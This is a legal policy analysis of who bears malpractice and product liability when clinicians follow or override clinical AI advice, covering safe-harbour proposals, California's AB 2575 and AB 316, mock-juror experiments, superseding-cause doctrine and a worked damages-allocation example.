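The study could not measure how doctors would have behaved if they had known about the protection. More of them might have followed the guidelines, and some patients might have avoided injury. Kachalia and colleagues thought this could be the rule's greatest benefit, but a review of old claims can only suggest it. Closed claims also don't show how many patients would have decided not to sue. *Creating Safe Harbors*, an article from the Emergency Medicine Residents' Association, cites an Oregon pilot study's more hopeful projection that a safe harbour would cut medical liability costs by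 over 5 percent. That may be compatible with the 1 percent figure, since a few expensive claims can account for much of the cost.

### Protection before the act or after it

The four protections differ in when a clinician must claim them and who decides whether she qualifies.

| Protection | When the clinician claims it | Who judges the clinical question | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas safe harbour | Before she acts | Nurses at her hospital, or its doctors if the dispute is about a doctor's order | Her job and, temporarily, her licence |
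| New Mexico safe harbour | Before she acts | Nobody has to | Her job, and reports to the nursing board |
| Guideline safe harbour | After a patient sues | A court, using the guideline | Malpractice damages |
| AB 2575 (vetoed) | After her employer punishes her | The Labor Commissioner could have left it undecided | Her job |

Claiming protection in advance gives a nurse better evidence. If she has told her supervisor that the alert doesn't account for her patient's leukaemia, the hospital can't easily argue later that she missed the signs of sepsis. Her warning also gives the supervisor time to call a doctor.

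The disadvantage of requiring an advance claim is that it excludes a nurse who silently ignores an alert, as most California laws do. An advance claim suits a dispute over staffing, which might arise once in a shift, better than software that raises alerts all day. In 2017 the Texas board's full request form was seven pages long, though the nurse did not fill in all of them. A nurse who disagreed with ten alerts would probably write up one and ignore the rest. A safe harbour for AI would need something much shorter, perhaps a button in the health record that saves the AI's output, the time and a sentence of explanation.

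### Would peer review have answered the veto?

Sending the clinical questions to a committee of nurses would have addressed most of the governor's objection to AB 2575. The Labor Commissioner could then have relied on the committee's finding when deciding why a hospital punished a nurse.

A Texas committee, however, decides whether following the instruction would have breached the nurse's duty to the patient. Often a careful nurse could reasonably either draw the blood or decline. The committee would then have to find the instruction acceptable, which would make the nurse who declined look wrong. A Californian committee should instead ask whether a careful nurse could have made the same decision. The Commissioner would still have to determine the employer's motive.

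A sixteen-day review is far too slow to help a patient with sepsis, but it only has to be quick enough to protect the nurse's pay. If the hospital had to wait for the finding before dismissing her, she might be better off than under AB 2575, which would have let her ask the Commissioner for temporary relief after she had lost her job. But a committee that meets two weeks later will usually know whether the patient had sepsis, so it would need a firm instruction to judge the override on what the nurse knew at the time.

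California would have to do more to make the review independent. Texas keeps a nurse's managers off the committee, but the members may still work for the hospital that bought the software, and the chief nurse can reject their findings. The Labor Commissioner has no such ties. Texas lets an employer contract with another organisation to run its reviews, and California could require this whenever a nurse disputes an AI tool. California would also have to change the confidentiality rule. According to the Texas board, the committee's records are inadmissible in administrative proceedings as well as in court, so a Commissioner bound by the same rule could not use the committee's finding.

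Outside reviewers would also need information about the software, because a patient's chart doesn't show how the developer tested the model. Early versions of AB 2575 would have required hospitals to disclose this kind of information.

### A fixed guideline or a changing output

A guideline is the same for everyone and exists before the patient arrives. Under the Institute of Medicine's definition, which Bovbjerg and Berenson quote, it is based on a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. A court can read it years later and check whether the doctor followed it.

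An AI recommendation applies to one patient at one moment. The same model may give a different answer an hour later or after an update, and the hospital may not keep the version the doctor saw. Following a recommendation is therefore much weaker evidence of good care than following guidance that experts have reviewed. A safe harbour for anyone who follows the software would treat every output as if it were such guidance, and would reward doctors for accepting bad ones.

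An earlier proposal, the Center for American Progress' *Reducing the Cost of Defensive Medicine*, suggested protecting physicians who documented that they had followed guidelines and who used decision support systems that incorporated them. That works when the software applies a published guideline, because anyone can check the software against it, but not when the software produces a predictive score based on patterns in past records.

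Guidelines could still help a doctor who overrides AI. Doctors who followed the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk would have sent those patients home. If a published guideline called for closer care of them, a safe harbour like Maine's would have protected a doctor who cited the guideline to defend keeping a patient with asthma in hospital, even if the law did not mention AI. Such a law would not have helped Melissa Beebe unless a guideline existed for judging sepsis in patients with leukaemia.

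## When a patient is harmed, is the clinician liable for following the AI or for overriding it?

Under malpractice law, a clinician can be liable for either choice if she failed to meet the standard of care and that failure caused the harm. The standard still rests largely on custom, so a doctor who gives customary treatment is fairly safe, whatever the AI recommended. But courts have decided very few cases about AI advice, and in experiments, mock jurors tend to judge doctors more harshly for rejecting it than for following it.

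### The eight-case analysis

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out when a doctor would be liable under existing American law. They imagined a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital uses AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI may recommend the standard dose or a much larger one, its advice may be right or wrong for her, and her doctor may follow or reject it, which makes eight cases. The table assumes only two doses are possible, so a doctor who rejects one gives the other. Its last column shows what might change if following the AI became the standard of care.

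| Case | AI recommends | Right for her? | Doctor | Result | Liable under customary care? | Liable if following AI were standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard dose | Yes | Follows | Good | No | No |
| 2 | Standard dose | Yes | Rejects | Harm | Probably | Probably |
| 3 | Standard dose | No | Follows | Harm | Probably not | Probably not |
| 4 | Standard dose | No | Rejects | Good | No | No |
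| 5 | Large dose | Yes | Follows | Good | No | No |
| 6 | Large dose | Yes | Rejects | Harm | Probably not | Possibly |
| 7 | Large dose | No | Follows | Harm | Probably | Probably not |
| 8 | Large dose | No | Rejects | Good | No | No |

The patient is harmed in four of the eight cases, but the doctor is probably liable in only two. In case 2 she rejects a correct recommendation of the standard dose, and in case 7 she follows an incorrect recommendation of the larger one. Both times she gave an unusual dose that harmed the patient. If she gave the standard dose and it failed, she is probably not liable, even if the AI had correctly recommended the larger dose. A lawyer could predict liability in all eight cases from the dose and the outcome, without knowing what the AI had recommended.

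Jurors rely on customary practice because they can't work out the right dose of a cancer drug themselves, and a defence expert can easily testify that most oncologists would have given the standard dose.

Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the conclusion of Price and his co-authors that, for a doctor who wants to avoid liability, AI is safest "as a confirmatory tool" that supports what she would have decided anyway. Sara Gerke, one of the co-authors, gave the same advice in an interview with Medical Economics (2025). The advice is sensible for the doctor but wastes much of what AI could offer. When the AI is better than customary care, doctors have a legal reason to reject its recommendations, and a patient harmed as a result probably can't recover damages.

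The analysis is harder to apply to a sepsis alert because it assumes the standard treatment is already known. If Melissa Beebe had wrongly refused to draw blood, a jury would have had to decide whether most oncology nurses would have done the same before anyone could place her in the table.

### If following the AI became standard care

Using AI could become standard practice, and so could following its advice. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for not using a highly accurate tool that would have prevented an error. Nurses seldom choose whether to use a tool such as a hospital's sepsis model, which usually monitors patients automatically, so the question for them is whether they must act on its alerts.

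Price and his co-authors, quoted in HealthExec, predicted that relying on AI will probably become a defence well before doctors are liable for rejecting it. One reason to expect this is that many states protect doctors who use a method accepted by a respectable minority of the profession. Once enough oncologists follow AI recommendations for unusual doses, this rule could protect the doctor in case 7. It would also still protect doctors who kept to the older treatment, perhaps long after most of their colleagues had changed, so for some years a doctor might be safe from liability whichever she chose.

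The change would probably come one tool at a time. An expert who testifies that careful doctors follow a particular system will be more convincing if the FDA has cleared it and a specialist society recommends it. A court is still unlikely to require doctors to follow the system in every case. A doctor who sent an asthmatic patient home because the pneumonia model recommended it would have been careless, however accurate the model was overall.

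Customary practice may come to matter less. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges but don't bind them, revised its standard for medical negligence. The older standard requires the care a reasonable practitioner would provide, which in practice means what practitioners customarily do. The new one requires the care that similar practitioners regard as competent, and a defendant can't excuse poor care by showing that many others provide it too (Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*).

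If all the nurses on a ward ignored an accurate sepsis alert, or all followed an inaccurate one, the older standard might protect them all, while the new one might protect none of them. For now, Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice, as they write in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*.

Mello also describes a hypothetical case that fits none of the eight. Ms Dee is a nurse in a hospital where an AI scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts her if it puts the risk of sepsis at 25 percent or more. It raises no alert for Mr Park, whose vital signs were already unusual because of his other conditions and recent surgery. By the time Ms Dee notices that he is getting worse, he is severely septic, and he dies.

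The AI gave Ms Dee no recommendation to follow or reject, but she may have watched Mr Park less closely because it issued no alert. Before the hospital adopted the AI, its nurses screened patients at the start of every shift by observation and with a simpler calculator. If careful nurses would still do that screening, the lack of an alert is a poor defence. She would have a better defence if the hospital had told her that the AI replaced the screening.

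### What courts have decided so far

In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) summarise their review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They went through 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software. Few of these concerned AI, and some had nothing to do with medicine. Some of the medical cases involved faults in care-management software or errors with devices, such as the reprogramming of an infusion pump that led to a lethal dose of morphine. Only one group of cases involved clinicians who consulted software when deciding on care.

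The most relevant decision in that group is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023). Physicians followed a heart screening program that wrongly classified a young adult as "normal" despite a family history of congenital heart defects. The patient died weeks later. The court allowed a trial on the claim that the physicians should have scrutinised the result or reached the right conclusion independently.

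The decision to allow a trial shows that a doctor can't end a lawsuit just by pointing to the software's answer, though it is not a finding of negligence. This fits the eight-case analysis, in which following bad advice is no defence if a careful doctor would have done something else. The developer's contract also gave the physicians the final decision, which helped the developer more than the physicians.

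Mello and Guha note that a model can work well for most people and badly for some, so it is hard for a harmed patient to prove that the doctor should have known its output was unreliable in their case. That difficulty should help clinicians defend themselves. It would have helped Beebe little, because she suspected the alert was wrong and knew why. If following it had seriously harmed her patient, she could hardly have claimed that the error was impossible to see.

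The paper also found that courts do not seem to distinguish AI from traditional software. A ruling about a simple dosing program could therefore influence a later case about a deep-learning model, even though a clinician can check the dosing program's rules but not the model's.

Judges appear to have settled little since 2024. HLC's 2026 overview, *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, still relies on the *Sampson* case. In England, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service, wrote in guidance updated in September 2026 that case law had not yet clarified the standard of care for treatment involving AI.

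*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, cites a report by Sokol that NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims in which AI is a possible factor. Sokol also reports that the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, has received referrals about doctors misusing AI. These reports come from an opinion article that did not present claims data, and AI may turn out to have had no effect on the patients in these claims.

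Errors may be common even if claims are few. Mello notes that few negligent injuries lead to a claim. Many more lawsuits settle than reach a jury, and a settlement creates no precedent. A patient may also not know that software contributed to a decision.

NHS Resolution lists questions that could arise in a claim involving AI, including whether the clinician relied on the system appropriately or failed to use her own judgment, whether she used it in line with guidance, training and regulatory approval, and whether she disregarded its known limitations. It also tells clinicians always to check an AI result before making a clinical decision. This guidance mainly warns against careless reliance, and none of the listed questions directly concerns a clinician who checked the result, disagreed with it and was wrong.

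### How mock jurors judge the same decisions

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) turned the chemotherapy example into an experiment in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* In March 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and showed each of them one of four versions of the story. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings suggesting a lower risk of liability. The researchers excluded about a third of the participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks, but the findings did not change when those participants were included.

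Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case. The average ratings were:

| Dose the doctor gave | Did the AI recommend it? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, later study | German adults | German doctors |
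|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Large | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Large | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

According to the eight-case analysis, the AI's advice should make no difference once the dose and the harm are fixed, but in the 2020 experiment it made a large difference. A doctor who gave either the standard dose of a cancer drug or five times that dose lost 1.22 points if the AI had recommended the other dose. A doctor lost only 0.68 points for giving the larger dose rather than the standard one, so disagreeing with the AI counted almost twice as much against the doctor.

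The later American results follow the same pattern, but the effects are much smaller. Disagreeing with the AI lowered the score by 0.42 points, about a third as much as in the earlier results, and giving the large dose lowered it by 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues present this as a successful replication, which is fair as far as the pattern goes. The effects may have shrunk because people have become less impressed by AI since 2020, or because the new instructions asked participants to imagine themselves as jurors in a lawsuit.

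Both studies suggest that a doctor who rejects an AI's recommendation of standard treatment and harms the patient is in a weak position. When the AI recommends unusual treatment, rejecting it gives her no clear advantage with American jurors, although lawyers would expect customary care to protect her. The German doctors were more lenient overall and rated accepting standard and unusual recommendations about equally. But they were volunteers from four academic hospitals and may be more comfortable with AI than the experts a court would appoint.

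Radiology cases are different because the doctor's error is a failure to see something. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues asked 1,334 people to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. They varied what participants learned about the AI, in some versions giving its false omission rate (the share of scans it clears that do contain an abnormality) or its false discovery rate (the share of scans it flags that contain none). AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the percentage who sided with the patient in each version.

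| What participants learned | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The AI's flag raised support for the patient by 17 percentage points in the brain bleed case and by 14 in the cancer case. But when the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, this did little to help the defence unless participants also learned how rarely the AI made such mistakes. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people treat AI as if it were "magic" until they learn its error rate.

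Telling participants the AI's false discovery rate cancelled the effect of the flag in the brain bleed case but made only a modest difference in the cancer case. The benefit of disclosing the rate might be even smaller in a real trial. If half of an AI's flags are false alarms, the patient's lawyer could argue, as no one did in the experiment, that a careful radiologist would look very hard at a scan with an even chance of showing a brain bleed.

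People also judge an override less harshly when the radiologist first reads the scan without the AI. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a study in which Bernstein and other colleagues gave 282 people two versions of the brain bleed case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it, and reported no bleed. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI, then again with the AI's result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. About 75 percent sided with the patient after the single reading, compared with 53 percent after the double reading. The lower figure is close to the earlier study's result when no AI was used.

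A nurse might get a similar benefit by assessing her patient before looking at the sepsis score. This is easier to do during a scheduled assessment than when an alert interrupts her work. It also takes time, and a jury could decide that someone who looked twice had even less excuse for missing the problem.

Jurors may also blame the clinician for part of what they see as the AI's fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, a study from November 2026, asked 199 Americans to divide the fault for harm involving generative AI among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. About a third gave the AI some of the blame. When told that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, participants often moved its share to the user and the victim. In a hospital, the user would normally be the clinician.

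### What an experiment can say about a verdict

These experiments isolate causes well because each participant reads a randomly assigned version of the story. Any difference between groups must therefore come from the detail the researchers changed or from random variation. In real lawsuits, cases in which a doctor ignored an AI warning would also differ from other cases in many other ways.

The percentages are a poor guide to how often patients would win. More than half of Bernstein's participants sided with the patient even when the radiologist had used no AI, although American doctors win most malpractice trials. Participants read a short account and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and must reach a verdict together. One expert might explain the AI's error rate, and another why a careful doctor would have taken the warning seriously.

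Hindsight may account for part of the penalty for overrides. The treatment harmed the patient in every version of the chemotherapy story, so participants who read about a rejection probably assumed that the AI had been right. A doctor who followed its advice had made the same mistake as a respected system, but a doctor who rejected it seemed to have turned down the correct answer. Jurors in a real case would also know that the patient was harmed, so this effect is more a concern for the defence than a flaw in the experiment.

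The experiments also don't account for how likely each decision was to cause harm. Tobia and colleagues give the example of a doctor who is extremely confident that the AI's advice would hurt her patient. If she overrides it and is wrong, jurors may judge her harshly, but if she is usually right, she will injure fewer patients and face fewer lawsuits. Following advice she believes is dangerous, in order to look reasonable afterwards, could easily increase her legal risk.

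Even so, lawyers can use such results, because the likely verdict influences what each side will accept in a settlement. Bernstein says in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that perceptions of AI are changing quickly along with the technology, so recent results are preferable.

### What a record of the override proves

For a 2025 study, *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, researchers interviewed ten physicians about AI that explains its recommendations. All ten worried that a doctor who relied on it without thinking could be negligent. One also worried that recording whether they accepted or rejected a recommendation could affect their liability. That concern is reasonable, because the same record can help either side in a lawsuit.

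Some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the patient's scans, according to the 2026 review *Radiologist burnout*. If a radiologist misses a brain bleed that the AI marked, the patient's lawyer can show jurors the marked image. But the stored findings could also help the radiologist if they show that the AI missed the bleed too or marked a different part of the brain. If the hospital doesn't store the findings, the two sides may have to rely on memories of what the AI showed.

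A written reason lets the clinician show how she reached her decision. If Beebe had refused the blood draw and chosen "not clinically indicated" from a menu, that would prove little except that she had seen the alert. A better note might record that leukaemia explained the abnormal white cell count, that the patient's temperature and blood pressure were normal, that she had told the physician, and that she would check again in thirty minutes. Jurors would see that she had considered sepsis and had a plan in case she was wrong. Because she would have written the note before anyone knew the outcome, they would have more reason to believe it than an explanation she gave at trial.

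The better note is also riskier if any of it is wrong. If the chart shows a fever at the time, the patient's lawyer can prove that she overlooked it. If she never made the second check, the lawyer can use her own words to show that she thought one was necessary. But writing nothing is also risky, because the system's log may show that she closed the alert after four seconds, and jurors would have to guess why.

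Clinicians who follow AI advice also need reasons for doing so. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends a justification other than the AI's recommendation itself. For example, a doctor who writes "AI advised antibiotics" can show that she checked the advice by adding that the patient had a fever and falling blood pressure.

Mello advises clinicians and hospitals to record the software's inputs, outputs and version, along with the reasons for accepting or rejecting a recommendation. NHS Resolution tells health organisations to track which version of each tool they were using at any time. Realistically, only the hospital can keep most of these records. A nurse can explain her decision in a sentence, but she can't preserve the model or calculate how often its alerts are false. In a lawsuit she may have to get the error rate from the hospital or developer, and either might prefer to blame her.

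### Proposals to change the malpractice rule

AB 2575 would have left the malpractice standard unchanged, and so would the proposed federal Right to Override Act. Under either bill, a nurse who got her job back after being fired for an override could still lose a malpractice suit over it.

PASNAP, the Pennsylvania health workers' union, wants clinicians to have immunity whether they override the AI or rely on it. In the chemotherapy example, this would matter most in the two cases where the doctor gave an unusual dose that harmed the patient, because she is probably liable in those cases now. If she gave the standard dose, she probably already has a good defence. An unconditional immunity would therefore mainly protect clinicians who departed from customary care.

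The union could reply that establishing a good defence still takes years and causes a great deal of worry, and that the experiments suggest jurors might punish a careful override. Those are reasons to let judges dismiss weak claims early, but they don't justify protecting a nurse who closed an alert without looking at her patient.

A malpractice safe harbour with conditions, such as examining the patient and recording the reasons for the decision, would avoid that result. But a clinician who met the conditions would usually have met the standard of care anyway, so the rule might change as few outcomes as the guideline safe harbour in the Oregon study. Its main value would be to tell clinicians in advance what they need to do.

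Missouri's failed SB 1598 would have made excessive reliance on AI a form of malpractice. A doctor who departs from customary care on bad AI advice is probably liable already, so the bill might have added little in court. It could still have made doctors more cautious about following AI. If the law shifts in favour of reliance, as Price and his colleagues predicted, a statute like this would slow that shift.

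The experiments give legislators a reason to treat following AI and overriding it differently. If jurors already sympathise more with doctors who follow AI, immunity for following it would add to the pressure to obey it, while protection for careful overrides would offset some of that pressure. A smaller step would be to guarantee that jurors hear how often the AI is wrong. This would not change the standard of care, and it would help either the patient or the doctor, depending on the error rate.

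A legislature could also keep the negligence standard and change who pays. NHS Resolution's schemes cover negligence claims arising from patient care, even if an employee used AI outside approved processes. They don't pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence. An American state could require hospitals to cover any damages their clinicians owe over AI advice. Many hospitals already cover their employees, so the main beneficiaries would be independent doctors. An injured patient would still have to prove negligence, but could then collect from the hospital that chose the software.

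## Can a developer or hospital escape liability because the clinician did not override?

Under existing California law, a developer or hospital will seldom avoid liability entirely because a clinician failed to catch an AI error. But it can ask the jury to assign part of the fault to the clinician, which may reduce what it pays. AB 2575, which the governor vetoed, would have prevented developers and hospitals from avoiding liability entirely on this ground, while still letting juries divide the fault.

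The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment cites the case of a nurse on a telephone advice line who followed a protocol that an algorithm suggested. She told the patient that the problem was benign, but the patient had pneumonia, acute respiratory failure and kidney failure, and died several days later. If the family sued the algorithm's developer, the developer might reply that any competent nurse would have heard how ill the patient was.

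### When a clinician's mistake breaks the link

To avoid paying anything, the developer could call the nurse's mistake a superseding cause, a later act that breaks the legal link between its own negligence and the death. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the state's model jury instruction on this defence, it would have to prove all of the following:

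1. *The nurse's mistake came after the developer's.* This is easy to show, because the developer had built the algorithm before she used it.
2. *A reasonable person would consider the mistake highly unusual or extraordinary.* This is much harder, because a nurse who follows the algorithm's suggestion is using it as intended.
3. *The developer had no reason to expect the mistake.* Automation bias is well known, and the Assembly Committee on Health cited research on it when it considered AB 2575. If the manual warned nurses against relying too heavily on the algorithm, the family could use that warning to show that the developer expected some of them to.
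4. *The harm was of a different kind from what the developer's own negligence might cause.* A missed case of pneumonia is just what a faulty triage tool might cause.

The developer would probably fail on the last three. It might still be able to make the argument to a jury, because judges decide the question themselves only when the facts allow one reasonable answer.

In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co* (Justice Sullivan, 1973), the California Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a drug company. A doctor gave Phyllis Stevens the antibiotic Chloromycetin after lung surgery. The drug destroyed her bone marrow's ability to make enough blood cells, and she died of pneumonia. The doctor testified that he had known of the danger, so the company argued that his negligence relieved it of liability. The court held that a jury could find that careless prescribing, even by doctors who knew the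 danger, was a foreseeable result of the company's salesmen and advertisements playing down the risk for years. It reinstated a $400,000 verdict against both the company and the doctor.

A developer that advertises its sepsis model as better than nurses' judgment would have the same problem. It could hardly persuade a jury that a nurse who then trusted the model had done something extraordinary.

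The defence can succeed when the later event is remote from the original wrong. The law firm Severson describes a case in which a company failed to warn about ageing tyres. A tyre burst in 2004 and injured a man, who then needed a mobility scooter. In 2011 a driver hit the scooter on a pedestrian crossing and killed him. The court held that the failure to warn was not a legal cause of his death, because nobody could have foreseen that it would lead to that accident.

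A clinician's extreme carelessness can also break the chain of causation. For example, a doctor might realise that the software has confused two patients and order the recommended drug anyway. The developer would then have a reasonable defence, but few clinicians who miss an AI error are that careless.

The closest decision on hospital software comes from Virginia and does not involve AI. According to Boranian (2022), a surgeon wanted a patient's blood oxygen monitored continuously after an operation. She chose "once" and "daily" from the ordering software's menus, which set the check for 10 a.m. each day. The software displayed that time correctly when it asked her to confirm the order. The patient did not get the continuous monitoring and allegedly suffered brain damage. His grandmother sued the developer, Cerner, for $50 million, according to the Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation*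 (2022).

A trial judge ruled for Cerner, but the appeals court sent the case to trial by two votes to one. Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Cerner ordered to stand trial in brain damage lawsuit* quotes the majority's view that a jury could find two design defects, and that Virginia law allows an injury to have more than one legal cause. The surgeon had entered the wrong order herself and had a chance to correct it. If her error does not automatically free a software company from liability, a nurse's failure to question the software's advice probably should not either.

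### Warning the clinician instead of the patient

A developer may also argue that it met its duty to warn by telling clinicians about the software's risks. Manufacturers normally have to warn the people who use their products, but under the learned-intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug, or of many medical devices, has to warn the doctor instead of the patient. Justice Groban (2024), in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, explains that doctors have the training to weigh the risks for a particular patient, while patients usually cannot evaluate technical information. If the maker adequately warns the doctor but she fails to tell the patient, the patient has a claim against her, not the maker.

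The rule does not protect a maker that failed to warn the doctor properly. The court held in *Stevens* that heavy promotion can also cancel out a warning whose wording looks adequate. The rule covers only the duty to warn, so a patient could still claim that the developer had tested its model carelessly.

It is unclear how the rule applies to clinical AI. It fits a cancer-dosing program that advises an oncologist fairly well, but it fits a sepsis alert less well, because the person who has to respond is often a nurse who cannot see why the alert appeared. The developer may have told the hospital's IT department that it never tested the model on leukaemia patients, but that warning may not have reached the ward. Another California rule sometimes lets a supplier rely on a knowledgeable buyer to warn the people who use a product. The developer could invoke that rule but would have to show that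 relying on the hospital was reasonable.

A maker does not have to warn of risks that the medical community already knows. This rule should not protect a developer who argues that every clinician knows AI makes mistakes, because a nurse who knows that still does not know which patients a particular model misjudges.

The patient must also show that a better warning would have made a difference. Michelle Himes had 26 sessions of electroconvulsive therapy and claimed that the device's maker had failed to disclose a risk of permanent brain damage and memory loss. A federal judge dismissed her claim because her doctor would have recommended the treatment anyway. The California Supreme Court held that she could still succeed by showing that her doctor would have told her about a stronger warning and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment. This rule would help a patient who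 had discussed an AI-recommended chemotherapy dose with her doctor. It would help little after a sepsis alert, because clinicians don't ask patients to consent to the use of a risk score.

### What section 1714.48 would have changed

AB 2575 would have added section 1714.48 to the Civil Code. Under the final text, as reproduced by GovBuddy, a defendant who "developed, modified, selected, or deployed" a clinical decision support system could not have argued that a health worker's failure to override its output was a superseding cause. This would have covered a hospital that only selected the software.

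The section kept the defendant's other defences. A developer could have presented evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people. It could also have shown that it took reasonable precautions, such as clearly disclosing the system's limitations to the hospital or clinic. Legislators added the provision on precautions after April. It did not require the disclosure to reach the clinician, so a developer could have relied on a document the nurse never saw.

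Because evidence about foreseeability remained admissible, the advice line's developer might still have been able to make part of the barred argument. It could not have called the nurse's mistake a superseding cause, but it might have argued that it was not negligent because it could not have foreseen a nurse ignoring such obvious symptoms. A judge would have had to decide at what point a permitted argument about the developer's own care became the barred one.

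The section also applied only to a failure to override. If a clinician typed in the wrong weight and the software calculated a dangerous dose from it, the developer could still have argued that the typing error was a superseding cause.

Subdivision (d), another late addition, made an exception for malpractice actions against individual licensed professionals who provide direct patient care. For example, if a doctor chose an AI tool for her own practice and a nurse failed to catch its bad advice, the doctor could still argue that the nurse's failure broke the causal link to the patient's injury. Without the exception, she would have lost the right to make that argument because she had "selected" the tool. The exception did not give her immunity, and it did not cover a hospital or other company that the patient sued.

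Section 1714.48 would have changed few verdicts, because the defence should rarely succeed under existing law. It would mainly have spared patients the cost of fighting the defence and removed the small chance that a jury would accept it. Even that small chance could have lowered settlements, because a developer that might owe nothing can offer less.

### The defence that California has already abolished

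A related law, AB 316, stops defendants from blaming the AI itself. It added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* gives the rule that a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law applies to every kind of AI, and because it covers use, it binds hospitals and clinicians as well as developers. The advice-line nurse could not defend herself by saying that the algorithm had acted on its own.

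The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no example of anyone winning with this defence. It cites Air Canada, whose chatbot misinformed a passenger about discounted fares. The airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay the passenger C$812.02. Business groups worried that AB 316 might prevent a defendant from presenting any evidence about how an AI system worked. Legislators responded that defendants could still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, and AB 2575 later used almost the same words.

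AB 316 stops developers from blaming the AI itself, but it does not make them automatically liable for every AI error. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) says that the measure leaves the grounds for liability unchanged and removes a theoretical defence that would probably have failed anyway. Developers can still blame the clinician who used the AI, although AB 2575 would have limited that argument.

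### Who pays in a $1.4 million case

Suppose an AI error leaves a patient with $1 million in economic damages, such as medical bills and lost earnings, and $400,000 in non-economic damages for pain and suffering. A jury finds the developer 60 percent at fault and the clinician 40 percent.

If the superseding cause defence succeeds, the developer owes nothing. The clinician is the only liable party left, so she owes the full $1.4 million.

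If the defence fails or the law bars it, the two kinds of damages follow different rules. Under *Civil Code section 1431.2*, as published by Public.Law, each defendant owes non-economic damages only in proportion to its share of the fault. The developer owes 60 percent of the $400,000 in non-economic damages, or $240,000, and the clinician owes $160,000. Liability for economic damages is joint, according to the law firm Shouse Law, so the patient can collect the whole $1 million from either defendant. A defendant who pays more than its share can try to recover the excess from the other.

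| | Developer, if the defence succeeds | Clinician, if the defence succeeds | Developer, if it fails or is barred | Clinician, if it fails or is barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic damages the patient can demand | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Non-economic damages the patient can demand | $0 | $400,000 | $240,000 | $160,000 |
| Most this defendant may have to pay the patient | $0 | $1,400,000 | $1,240,000 | $1,160,000 |
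| Final share if both can pay | $0 | $1,400,000 | $840,000 | $560,000 |

The patient cannot collect more than $1.4 million in total, but joint liability matters if the clinician cannot pay in full. Suppose the clinician has $1 million of insurance and no other assets. If the defence succeeds, the patient loses $400,000. If it fails, the developer can pay $1.24 million and the clinician's insurer the remaining $160,000.

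Barring the defence would also help the clinician, whose final share falls from $1.4 million to $560,000.

The example leaves out California's cap on non-economic damages in malpractice cases, which the California Supreme Court considered alongside section 1431.2 in *Rashidi v. Moser* (2014). The cap protects health care providers but not software developers, so if non-economic damages were much larger, it could reduce what the clinician owes without reducing the developer's share.

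### What changes when the hospital employs the clinician

If a hospital employs the nurse in the example, it is liable for her negligence, and the patient can collect the $1.16 million from the hospital. The hospital cannot reduce that amount by arguing that only the nurse was at fault. According to a passage from *Markow v. Rosner* (2016) that Alexi quotes, the division of non-economic damages does not apply to a defendant who is liable only for someone else's fault.

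A hospital gains nothing by calling its own nurse's mistake a superseding cause, because it has to pay for that mistake anyway. The hospital may also be at fault itself, for example for ignoring complaints about the software. If the jury put 15 percent of the fault on the hospital and 25 percent on the nurse, the hospital would be liable for 40 percent.

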